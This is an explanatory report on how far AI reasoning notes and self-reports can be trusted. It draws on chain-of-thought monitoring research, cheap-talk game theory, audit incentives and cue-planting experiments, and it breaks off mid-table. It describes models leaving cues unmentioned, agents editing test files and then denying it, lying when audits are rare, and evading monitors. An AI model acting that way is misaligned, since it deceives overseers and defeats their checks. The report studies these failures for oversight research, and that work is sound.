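# How much an AI system's reasoning notes and self-reports tell its developers

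## What reasoning notes and self-reports are, and what makes them informative

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build assistants on these models, and most recent assistants write out some working before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and drop what fails. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought or scratchpad; this report calls it reasoning notes. Assistants also make self-reports, which are statements about their own reasons, past actions, knowledge or internal state. For example, an assistant makes a self-report when it answers a user who asks why it deleted a file or whether it is sure of a date.

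Developers would like to treat reasoning notes and self-reports as evidence. If a system plans in its notes to cheat on a test, anyone who reads them can see the plan, and a system that could accurately explain its own mistakes would be much easier to repair. But the model produces notes and explanations by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe the system's internal processing.

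### How a model writes, and why its notes can change the answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This loop produces the model's notes, answers and self-reports. The notes come before the answer, so they are part of the input the network uses to compute it.

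Some tasks require a model to write reasoning notes. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only when the model writes a token and the network reads that token in at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, must at some point pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory.

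A sample output in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, shows the pattern on a small scale. Each step after the first needs a number from the step before. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 21.

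A model could probably do a sum that small without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish hard tasks, where a model has to write its reasoning out, from easier ones, where it may do so only because of a tendency left by training, which can fade or change. Even when a model has to write its reasoning out, the notes are only guaranteed to contain some of the information it uses. They may omit other relevant information, and a person may not be able to understand what they contain.

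The answer can also draw on the question directly, because the network has access to both the question and the notes while it computes the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the notes and one straight from the prompt. When the network relies on the direct route, the notes may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

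An invented example shows how hard it is to tell the two routes apart from outside. A user writes: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. How long is the journey? A colleague makes it 3 hours 35 minutes." The model writes in its notes: "9:40 to 12:40 is three hours. 12:40 to 13:15 is 45, no, 35 minutes. Total 3 hours 35 minutes." It correctly answers "3 hours 35 minutes". Later the user asks whether the colleague's figure influenced its answer, and the model replies, "No, I worked it out from the two times."

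That may be true, or the network may have taken the colleague's figure at once and written a subtraction to fit. It may also have begun a real subtraction, mistakenly got 45, and then changed it to 35 because of the colleague's figure. All three processes could produce exactly these words. Researchers call the colleague's remark a cue, a piece of information in the prompt that might influence the answer, and much of the experimental work consists of planting cues on purpose.

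### What training does to notes and to self-reports

A model first learns to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, which is why its notes read like a person working through a problem. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

If the grader looks only at final answers, training still changes the notes because it strengthens whatever notes tended to lead to good answers, but nobody rewards the notes for looking good. Korbak and colleagues see the opportunity for oversight in such notes, which can contain things that a graded answer would not, including an intention to misbehave.

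Self-reports have no such protection, because they are part of the output that users read and graders score. Training therefore favours explanations that sound helpful and harmless, and graders who cannot see inside the network often cannot tell an accurate explanation from a plausible one.

Notes are also only partly protected from training pressure. The same network writes both notes and answers, so training that makes the answers look better may do the same to the notes. If the people who rate answers can see the notes, the notes may influence their ratings. Korbak and colleagues add that developers who read notes to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over many rounds, end up selecting for models whose notes reveal less.

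Some developers may also want to grade the notes directly for brevity, valid steps or inoffensive language, a practice researchers call process supervision. It could make models reason more safely, but it could also teach them to write notes that score well. Nobody has settled which effect matters more. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says process supervision might prove the right choice even if it makes the notes somewhat less informative.

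### What a developer gets to see

Claims about "the model's reasoning" often rest on quite different material. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access, starting with the closest to the computation: the activations and the causal pathways through them, the raw notes, a processed version of the notes such as a summary, and the explanation that the user reads.

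The activations for the train question are a complete record in the sense that the answer came entirely from them. But they are unlabelled numbers, and Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that turning the study of activations into reliable oversight tools would take further breakthroughs. The raw notes leave out whatever the network computed without writing it down, and they may include steps that did not affect the answer.

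A summary loses more information. For the train question, it might read, "Split the journey at 12:40 and added the two parts." This leaves out the slip and its correction, which is where a reader who suspected the colleague's influence would have looked. Li and colleagues warn that summaries may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add coherence that the original lacked. They did not test this, because their experiments used only activations and raw notes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) offers some direct evidence. The full notes of the Claude models it examined were about five times as long as the summaries that customers received, and one summary of a mathematics solution covered only the closing remarks on how to format the answer.

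A model's final explanation can omit what its notes plainly contain. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for keywords in the outputs of models that had received planted hints. It found that one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in its notes in 93% of cases but never in its answers. Keyword matching is crude, but it is unlikely to account for such a wide gap on its own.

A developer that trains a model can store all four levels, but one that builds a product on another company's model usually cannot. Anthropic never returns the raw notes to its customers. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on many of its models, an empty field. OpenAI shows users of its hosted models a summary at most, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. It does make raw notes available for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run,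 according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Access also affects research. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, it used outside models whose full notes were accessible.

When a model is asked to explain an answer it gave earlier in a conversation, whether it still has its notes depends on the product. In the multi-step example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the software carries questions and answers forward from step to step and discards the notes. A model explaining its train answer would then have only the question and the answer, and would write an explanation that fits them, much as a stranger would. Anthropic's customers receive the full notes in encrypted form and send them back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers use them to rebuild the original text for the model.

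### Four questions that need separate answers

Li and colleagues also distinguish four properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model's reasoning "transparent". The last column applies each property to the train example.

| Property | Question | What counts as evidence | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the reader get any reasoning text at all? | The text is available | The provider returns a summary without "45, no, 35" |
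| Faithfulness | Do the notes reflect the computation behind the answer? | Activations encode the step, and that encoding contributes to the answer | The figure came from the colleague and the subtraction was for show |
| Monitorability | Can a given reader detect the behaviour in question? | The reader beats a simple baseline on fresh cases | The reader takes the correction for an ordinary slip |
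| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact internal cause? | A change to one site or direction in the network changes the behaviour predictably | Many parts of the network each carry a little of the colleague's influence |

Visibility is the weakest of the four and the easiest to mistake for the others. A provider can establish it by turning on a display setting.

Faithful notes are of little use to a reader who cannot judge the argument they record, such as one about computer memory. In one of two case studies by Li and colleagues, a panel of models graded security analyses no more accurately than a rule that always gave the most common grade, even though the panel had the code, the notes, the answer and a reference answer. A reader's success also doesn't prove that the notes were informative. In the other study, a monitor correctly identified every case in which a cue had changed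 the answer, but so did a rule that looked only at the answer. Failing to find a compact internal cause doesn't show that notes are unfaithful either, because the cause may be spread across the network or the search method may be too weak.

Knowing that the model needed its notes also helps less than one might hope, because a model may need the act of writing, or some of the content, and still write down a bad derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked working on grade-school mathematics and found that correct answers often came with invalid notes, especially on harder problems.

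*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) lists three ways a reader might miss an influence under these conditions. First, a personal attribute such as sex might subtly tilt the reasoning towards one answer. Second, the model might use the attribute implicitly. For example, normal ranges for a thyroid test may differ between men and women, and a model could apply the right range without mentioning why. Third, the network might reason about the attribute explicitly in its activations and leave it out of the text. The paper offers these as hypotheses and does not establish how often each occurs. The thyroid example involves no concealment, as a doctor might also leave the reason out of a note.

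Researchers disagree about how closely faithfulness and monitorability depend on each other. Jia, Benton and Easley hold that notes are useful for monitoring only if they faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Taken literally, that seems too strong. A system might write "this test looks odd" nearly every time it goes on to cheat, and hardly ever otherwise. Even if the phrase played no part in the computation, a reader who watched for it would catch most of the cheating. The worry is still partly justified, because if the system doesn't need the phrase in order to cheat, the next round of training may remove the phrase while the cheating stays.

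### How far a text should move an estimate

A reasoning note or self-report is informative if it should change a developer's estimate of what the system computed, did or will do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change by comparing how often the text would appear if a suspicion about the system were true with how often it would appear if the suspicion were false.

In the example of the colleague's figure, suppose the developer's starting probability that the model used the cue is 50%. Suppose also that the notes mention the cue only when the model used it, and even then only some of the time. The mention rate is how often the notes mention the cue when the model used it. The notes in the example don't mention the colleague, so the developer has to judge how likely it is that the model used the cue anyway.

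In 1,000 such cases, the model uses the cue in 500 and ignores it in 500. With a mention rate of 25%, the notes mention the cue in 125 of the cases where the model used it and omit it in the other 375. They also omit it in all 500 cases where the model ignored it. That makes 875 cases with no mention, and the model used the cue in 375 of them, or 43%. A developer who sees no mention of the cue therefore learns very little, because the probability that the model used it falls only from 50% to 43%.

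With a mention rate of 90%, the notes don't mention the cue in only 50 of the 500 cue-driven cases. That makes 550 cases in total where the notes don't mention the cue. The model used the cue in 50 of them, so the estimate falls to 9%. The notes are word for word the same in both calculations, and the estimate changes only because the mention rate is different.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *m* the mention rate, the probability that the model used the cue, given silent notes, is

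*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

The developer's initial estimate matters as much as the mention rate. Suppose a developer has good grounds to think there is a 90% chance that the system used a cue, and the system mentions the cues it uses nine times in ten. If the notes don't mention the cue, the chance that the system used it is still 47%.

In this example, a mention proves that the cue mattered only because we assumed that notes never mention an unused cue. In practice, a system may well mention a colleague's figure in its notes and then ignore it. If the notes mention the cue in 90% of the cases where it mattered and in 30% of those where it did not, a mention raises the estimated probability that the cue mattered from 50% to 75%, and the absence of a mention lowers it to 12.5%. If the two rates were equal, neither would change the estimate, however candid the notes sounded.

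The same calculation applies to the model's later denial. Suppose the model says "No, I worked it out from the two times" whenever it did not use the cue, and also in 95% of the cases where it did. The denial then lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the model used the cue from 50% to 49%. The denial is usually true when the cue played no part, but it is nearly worthless as evidence because the developer would very likely have heard it either way.

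The starting probability should reflect everything the reader already has, especially the answer and the record of the system's actions. Notes are informative to the extent that they add to that evidence. They often add a lot. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than one that read the notes.

Researchers have to measure the mention rate, because this arithmetic can't supply it. They need cases where they know by other means that the model used the cue, and must then assume that the rate carries over to the case at hand. A rate measured on exam questions with a planted hint may not hold for an agent that has found a way around its security controls, and further training can change the rate.

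### What "unverifiable" means

Self-reports and notes are hard to use because many of their claims are unverifiable, in the limited sense that the developer has no direct record of the reason or state being reported. If an agent reports that it ran the test suite, the developer can check a log, but no log records why the agent chose one fix over another. The developer can record the model's activations, but these are numbers, and someone would have to show which of them amounted to the reason.

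A developer can still check some of these claims, either by waiting or by doing extra work. It can compare a prediction about what the system will do with what the system later does. A statement such as "I am 80% sure" means little on its own, but over several hundred questions the developer can compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers. For the train question, the developer could delete the colleague's remark and ask again many times. If the model then often answered 3 hours 45 minutes, its denial would look doubtful. If it always answered 3 hours 35 minutes, the developer would know that the model could reach that answer without the colleague's figure, but not whether it had done so the first time.

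## What game theory says about unverifiable reports when interests differ

The value of a report that a developer cannot check depends partly on what the system stands to gain if the developer believes it. Economists have studied this problem mostly with human advisers in mind. Their standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), quantifies how much a reader can learn from a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's own.

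### A sender, a receiver and a gap between them

In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, which means that sending it does not directly change either party's payoff, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot verify it.

Suppose a coding agent has finished a batch of changes and has information about what share of them works. Call this share *t*. The developer doesn't know *t* and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After reading the agent's report, the developer chooses what share of the batch, *y*, to ship without further review. The developer would like *y* to equal *t*. The agent's score rises when more of its work ships, though shipping a lot of broken code hurts the score too, so its best outcome is *y* = *t* +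 *b*. The number *b* is the gap between the two sides, and both know it. Each side loses the square of the distance from its own ideal:

developer's payoff = −(*y* − *t*)²

agent's payoff = −(*y* − *t* − *b*)²

If the agent always reported *t* exactly and the developer believed it, the agent could do better by reporting *t* + *b*, because the developer would then ship exactly the share that suits the agent. A developer who expected this could subtract *b* from every report, but then the agent would do best to add 2*b*, and so on. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

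The game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, which game theorists call babbling. If the developer ignores every message and ships half the batch, the agent has no reason to vary its messages with *t*, and the developer is then right to ignore them. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that babbling makes it trivial to find *some* equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. Babbling is an equilibrium even when *b* is zero and both sides would gain from informative messages, so a useless report doesn't prove a conflict of interest.

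### Why vague reports can be honest

Between these extremes, Crawford and Sobel found that every equilibrium has the same form. The sender divides the range of *t* into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval *t* lies in. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a *Corrigendum*. The theorem itself stands.)

With *b* = 0.1, for example, the agent can say "low" when less than 0.3 of the batch works and "high" otherwise. The developer then ships the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Suppose *t* is 0.2, so the agent would like the developer to ship 0.3. If the agent says "low", the developer ships 0.15 less than that, and if it says "high", the developer ships 0.35 more. The agent would like to exaggerate slightly, but it can only exaggerate by a lot, so it does best to report truthfully.

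The cut has to fall where the agent is indifferent between the two messages, which happens when its ideal lies halfway between the two actions. At *t* = 0.3 the ideal is 0.4, and 0.4 is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Writing out the same condition for any three neighbouring cuts gives a simple rule:

length of the next interval = length of this interval + 4*b*

If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. This limits how finely the agent can report, whatever words it has available.

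Without any message, the developer's average squared error is 1/12, the variance of *t*. The next table shows how much of this error the most informative equilibrium removes. For *b* = 0.1, *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the remaining variance as 37/1200, which is 37% of 1/12.

| Gap *b* | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
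| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Reports lose little information when the gap in interests is small, but a lot when it is moderate. At *b* = 0.05, the lowest interval covers 13% of the range and the highest covers 53%, so an agent biased towards good news is fairly precise about bad work and vague about good work. If it writes "87% of the changes pass", a developer who accepts this model should conclude only that the share is above 47%.

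The agent loses from this vagueness too. In this version of the model, its average loss equals the developer's plus *b*², as Blume and colleagues note, so better informing the developer helps both equally. The agent would do better if it could commit to telling the truth, but it cannot do so through cheap talk.

These limits depend on the channel. Blume and colleagues study a channel that occasionally replaces the message sent with a random one. At *b* = 0.1, replacing about one message in 126 lowers the remaining variance from 37/1200 to 36/1200, and with noise some communication is possible for any gap below one half. To allow for errors, the developer assumes the truth is slightly better than the lowest messages indicate, which brings the action closer to what the agent wanted. The gain is small, but it shows that the 0.25 limit applies to a single message over a reliable channel, not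 to all communication.

### "I did not cheat"

Some of the reports that matter most to a developer leave less room for partial honesty. Suppose a developer asks an agent whether it edited a test file so that its broken code would pass, and the agent scores better when the developer trusts it, whether or not it edited the file.

If one answer earned more trust than another, an agent that had cheated and an agent that had not would both give it. Their answers therefore earn the same trust and cannot improve the developer's decision. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of cheating, Bayes' rule leaves it at 20% after the agent says "I did not cheat", because the agent is equally likely to say this whether or not it is true. A lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants how good they are, and every applicant claims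 to be a good employee.

In the earlier example, an agent with mostly broken code did not want the developer to ship everything. How much it wanted shipped depended on how much of the code worked, and this shared interest with the developer made its reports informative. By contrast, a cheating agent and an honest one both want the developer to believe them.

Many real reports fall between the two examples, and developers have no known general shortcut for working out where. Babichenko and colleagues proved that, in games with many states and many actions, deciding whether the receiver can do better than under babbling is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large problems of this class in reasonable time.

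The argument about denials is valid, but it rests on the strong assumption that the system always prefers to be believed. Such a system would never admit to cheating, yet language models sometimes do. Either their training has not fully instilled that preference or something else in training opposes it. Experiments that put language models in the sender's position show how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

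### How checks restore information

A developer who can check some of the reports can make the denial informative again. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a lie that goes undetected, *L* what it loses if the developer catches the lie, and *q* the probability that the developer catches it. An agent that admits to cheating gets zero. Lying then earns (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average, so honesty pays when

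*qL* > (1 − *q*)*g*.

The developer has to catch more than half of all lies if the loss equals the gain, but only slightly more than one in ten if the loss is nine times the gain. Above that threshold, the agent admits cheating, so its denials are true. If the detection rate is below it, the agent always denies cheating, and the developer still learns nothing from denials it doesn't audit.

The probability *q* is the chance that the developer audits a report multiplied by the chance that an audit reveals a lie. A developer who audits a fifth of all reports and detects half of the lies in them has a *q* of 10%. If an audit cannot reveal the lie, *q* is zero and no penalty deters it, however large. Audits are least useful for checking self-reports about reasons, because logs record what an agent did but not why.

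Raising the penalty can also lead innocent agents to confess, because audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns a truthful denial with probability *f*. An agent that did not cheat will deny cheating only if (1 − *f*)*g* exceeds *fL*. With *q* at 10% and *f* at 1%, the loss must be more than 9 times the gain to deter liars, but less than 99 times the gain to keep innocent agents from confessing. If audits condemned liars and innocent agents equally often, no penalty would satisfy both conditions.

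The agent also must not be able to tell which lies would succeed. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of an art dealer whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a perfect fake that nobody can spot, or a fake that an expert would spot. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a perfect fake and loses 5 from selling a detectable fake. The buyer gains 1 from an original and loses 5 from either fake. A dealer who can tell all three apart will always try to pass off a perfect fake as an original, so the buyer never buys and both get nothing.

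Now suppose the dealer knows whether the piece is fake but not how good a fake it is. Selling a fake then earns +1 half of the time and −5 the other half, an average of −2, so the dealer prefers to be honest. The buyer can believe the dealer, and each gains 1/3 on average. In the audit formula, *g* = 1, *L* = 5 and *q* = 1/2. By the same reasoning, audits will probably be much less useful if an AI system can recognise when developers are testing it, because *q* is then high in the tests and close to zero everywhere else.

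Developers could also ask more than one system. Arieli and colleagues show that with at least three equally informed senders, there is an equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth and the receiver follows the majority, since no single sender can change the outcome by lying. But the senders can all lie together. Three copies of one model have had the same training and would probably lean in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence.

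### Documents and reputations

Sometimes a system can prove what it claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with research that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the coding agent has a tamper-proof log of what share of its changes works and can either show it or keep quiet. If the developer treated silence as average, every agent with a result above 0.5 would show its log. The silent agents would then average 0.25, so every agent above 0.25 would show its log too. This reasoning repeats until only the worst result stays hidden, so the developer learns every agent's result even though the agents always want to look good.

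The developer has to know that the log exists and that the agent can easily show it. If logs sometimes went missing for innocent reasons, an agent with a bad result could withhold its log and be mistaken for one whose log was missing. The method also needs a document that settles the question, so it cannot help establish a model's reasons.

Repeated dealings work differently, by putting future trust at risk. Suppose that being trusted is worth *v* in every round, that a caught lie ends the trust for good, and that a payoff one round later counts for a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. The loss from a caught lie is then

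*L* = *δv* / (1 − *δ*).

With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the loss is 9, so an agent that could gain 1 by lying does better by being honest if the developer catches more than 10% of lies. For a lie that would gain it 50, the chance of being caught would have to be above about 85%. A long record of honesty about small matters therefore gives limited assurance of honesty about a large one.

It is also unclear who bears the loss when a lie is discovered. A model that starts each conversation afresh does not carry a reputation from one to the next, as a human adviser does. The developer can remember the lie, but discovering it changes the model's later behaviour only if the developer retrains the model or the model considers the possibility of being caught when it writes.

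A dislike of lying can also make reports more informative, even without an audit. Suppose the sender's payoff falls by *k* times the square of its exaggeration, and there is no upper limit to what it can report. In the earlier model, the sender would respond to every correction by exaggerating more. Here it exaggerates by exactly *b*/*k*, and a receiver who knows this can subtract that amount to recover the truth. Blume and colleagues summarise a 2007 model by Kartik and coauthors with fully revealing equilibria of this kind. Honesty training might give a language model something like this dislike of lying, so its reports could be exaggerated but still informative. The reader would have to measure the exaggeration to correct for it.

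### When the grader cannot tell what is true

This section has so far assumed a conflict of interest, but training can also create one by accident. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes how.

Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The system predicts what will happen in the room, and its internal state may contain information the camera misses, for example that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The developers want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

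Two different reporters would do well in this training. One translates what the system has computed about the room into plain words. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera picture would conclude and gives that as its answer. When the picture is accurate, they give the same answers and earn the same score. They differ only when the picture misleads people, which is when the developers most need the truth.

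Graders' mistakes make the problem worse because they penalise true reports that look false, whereas the audit model with *q* at zero only leaves lies unpunished. Suppose the picture fools the people who supply the answers in 20 of 1,000 training cases. The truthful reporter scores 980, and the one that imitates human judgement scores 1,000. Training will therefore tend to favour whatever looks true to the grader.

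The same could happen with the train question. If the network took the colleague's figure, an accurate admission would look strange to a grader who saw a tidy subtraction in the notes, and it might score lower than a denial. This could happen even if nobody wanted a dishonest model. How often it happens in practice is an empirical question that the thought experiment doesn't answer.

### In what sense a trained model is a sender

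Game theory describes senders who choose messages to satisfy their preferences. A language model may or may not do anything like this, but the mathematics requires only a ranking of outcomes and a process that makes messages with better outcomes more frequent. Reinforcement learning supplies both, because the grader's scores rank the outcomes and training strengthens whatever scored well. The gap *b* is the distance between the developer action that earns the model the best score and the action that is best for the developer.

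Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether this is enough by having two very simple learning programs play the Crawford-Sobel game against each other for up to ten million rounds. The sender kept a table of estimated payoffs for each message in each state, and the receiver kept a similar table for each action after each message. Each program usually chose the option with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and adjusted the estimate for its choice after each payoff. Neither program stored anything about past rounds beyond its table or modeled the other player.

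The two programs nevertheless settled into equilibrium play, and their messages carried less information as the gap between their interests grew. At intermediate gaps, the messages carried about as much information as in the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. This is good evidence that selection by reward can make a program behave like a biased adviser without any intention to mislead.

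The equilibrium figures are less reliable as predictions of what training produces. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) also used a table-based learner as the sender, but paired it with a receiver that always knew the sender's current habits and responded optimally. When their interests were identical and there were 21 possible states, the learner reached at least 98% of the greatest possible benefit in all 1,000 runs, even when it started from pure babbling. It never reached full disclosure, because its occasional random messages made the receiver cautious, and the learner then gained by exaggerating.

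Calvano and colleagues proved that this learner cannot settle on any of the Crawford-Sobel equilibria when the gap in interests is large enough to matter. In simulations with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, it used one or a few broad messages for high states and nearly distinct messages for low states. The meanings of the low-state messages kept shifting. The learner would start using a slightly higher state's message for a low state, the receiver would adjust, and the cycle would repeat. The messages were still more informative than those in the best equilibrium, and both sides did better.

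This limits a claim in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, that an informative protocol will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. That may be right for any fixed protocol, but information can persist while the protocol keeps changing. The reader then has to keep up with the changes. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender would get less information, though they did not test this. Developers are often the slower learners, since they may measure how often a model mentions its cues and then train it further.

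A released model's reports are easier to interpret in one respect, because its network no longer changes. In the same circumstances, the relation between what it has computed and how likely it is to write each message stays the same. A developer can measure this relation and use it, as a receiver could with a sender who had committed to a policy. The most useful question about a finished model is therefore how it reports now. The game-theoretic argument gives developers a reason to expect unreliable reports where training rewarded the model for being believed.

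Both studies used tables with a small number of states, which differ greatly from a language model. A language model is first trained on human writing, where words already have meanings and people often tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Condorelli and Furlan note that human players in laboratory versions of the game reveal more information than even the most informative equilibrium predicts. A model that imitates human writing may have a similar tendency. In further simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a small penalty for departing from literal meaning, or a few receivers who took messages at face value, led the learner to use words in their natural sense. These results suggest more honesty than the basic theory predicts, but the theory cannot be used to derive how much more.

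The sender model also fits self-reports better than it fits reasoning notes, provided that nobody grades the notes.

### Notes that the model needs are not cheap talk

Notes also differ from cheap talk because a false note can lead the model itself to a wrong answer. In a cheap-talk game, the message affects the outcome only through the receiver, but a note can also affect the model's own next step. In the earlier calculation of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the first division left a remainder of 147. If the model wrote 137 to mislead a reader and then relied on that number, the following divisions would give 1 instead of 21.

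This protection is stronger the more the model needs the notes to reach a correct answer. If falsifying them lowers the chance of a correct answer by *h*, and a correct answer adds *V* to the model's score, then falsifying them lowers the expected score by *hV*. The model gains from falsifying them only if misleading the reader is worth more than *hV*. For a sum that the network can do without writing, *h* is close to zero and the notes have little more protection than any other statement, but *h* may be close to one on a long task where each step depends on the last.

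Emmons and colleagues drew a closely related distinction in 2025, which Li and colleagues summarise as chain of thought as rationalisation versus chain of thought as computation. Notes are rationalisation when they justify an answer the model could have reached without them, and computation when they carry steps the model needs. Emmons and colleagues argue that monitorability, not faithfulness, is what matters for monitoring a system while it runs.

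The distinction applies to steps more than to whole texts. In the train example, the subtraction might be a rationalisation of the colleague's figure, while a later step in the same notes that uses the result might be real computation. The distinction is most reassuring about the most ambitious misconduct. An agent working out a long plan to get around its security controls would probably need to write much of it down, but it could slightly favour the answer a user seems to want without writing anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested the idea with planted clues that are too complex to use without written working.

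A model's need for its notes protects only the content that its computation uses. To edit a test file, an agent may have to write down which file and which line, but it doesn't have to write that the edit is cheating. It could call the change a routine repair and still make the same edit. In principle, it could also do necessary work in wording that means one thing to the network and another to a reader, if training had taught it to. This would take some skill, and mistakes would make some of its answers wrong, so the formula still applies with a smaller *h*. A developer who wants to rely on the protection has to find out how large *h* is for the particular model and task, and whether the model needs to write down the incriminating part of its reasoning.

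## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the notes mention it

To measure a mention rate, researchers need cases in which they know that a cue changed the answer, so they plant cues themselves.

### How the experiment works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say C. The researcher then asks again with a cue in the prompt that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to the cued option, because the cue probably changed those answers, and checks whether the notes mention the cue. The mention rate is the share of these cases in which they do.

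A model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so a switch to the cued answer does not prove that the cue worked. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR put 198 hard science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without any cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a cue to the right answer, a researcher would have attributed all 16 changes to the cue and faulted the notes for not mentioning it.

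Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, according to *Lie to Me*, Richard Young's study of open models. Their cues included an expert's opinion and a pattern in the positions of the right answers to sample questions. The cues shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two models trained to write long notes. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

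### Results for 12 models and six kinds of cue

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. They came from nine model families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model answered 498 four-option questions, 300 from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random, and all six cues pointed to it. The experiment took 5,976 runs without a cue and 35,856 with one, or 41,832 in all.

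One cue moved the chosen wrong option to position A without adding any text. It changed just 186 answers, so Young left it out of the comparison. The other five cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which they appeared. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the notes acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, found an acknowledgement in 82.6%.

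| Cue in the prompt | Answers changed | Mention rate, Claude judge | Mention rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
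| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young had predicted that models would leave subtler cues, such as the metadata tag, out of their notes more often than obvious ones. By the Claude judge's count, they instead left out social pressure most often and rule-breaking least often. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, while admitting deference conflicts with their training to reason independently. The study did not test this explanation. The wording may also matter, because the prompt about unauthorised access included an explicit instruction to use the information, which makes it harder to leave unmentioned.

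The lowest mention rate in the table is probably too low. Reordering the options moved about 3% of answers to the chosen wrong option without adding any text for the notes to mention. If chance moved as many answers in the runs with the supposed earlier answer, it would account for 186 of the 650 cases, and the notes would mention the cue in about 50% of the rest. Chance matters much less for the other text cues because they changed many more answers.

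Rates also varied widely between models. The last column of the next table gives the probability that a cue changed the answer when the notes don't mention it. It applies the earlier formula to the Claude judge's rate, for a developer who starts at 50%.

| Model | Claude judge | Estimate after silence | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
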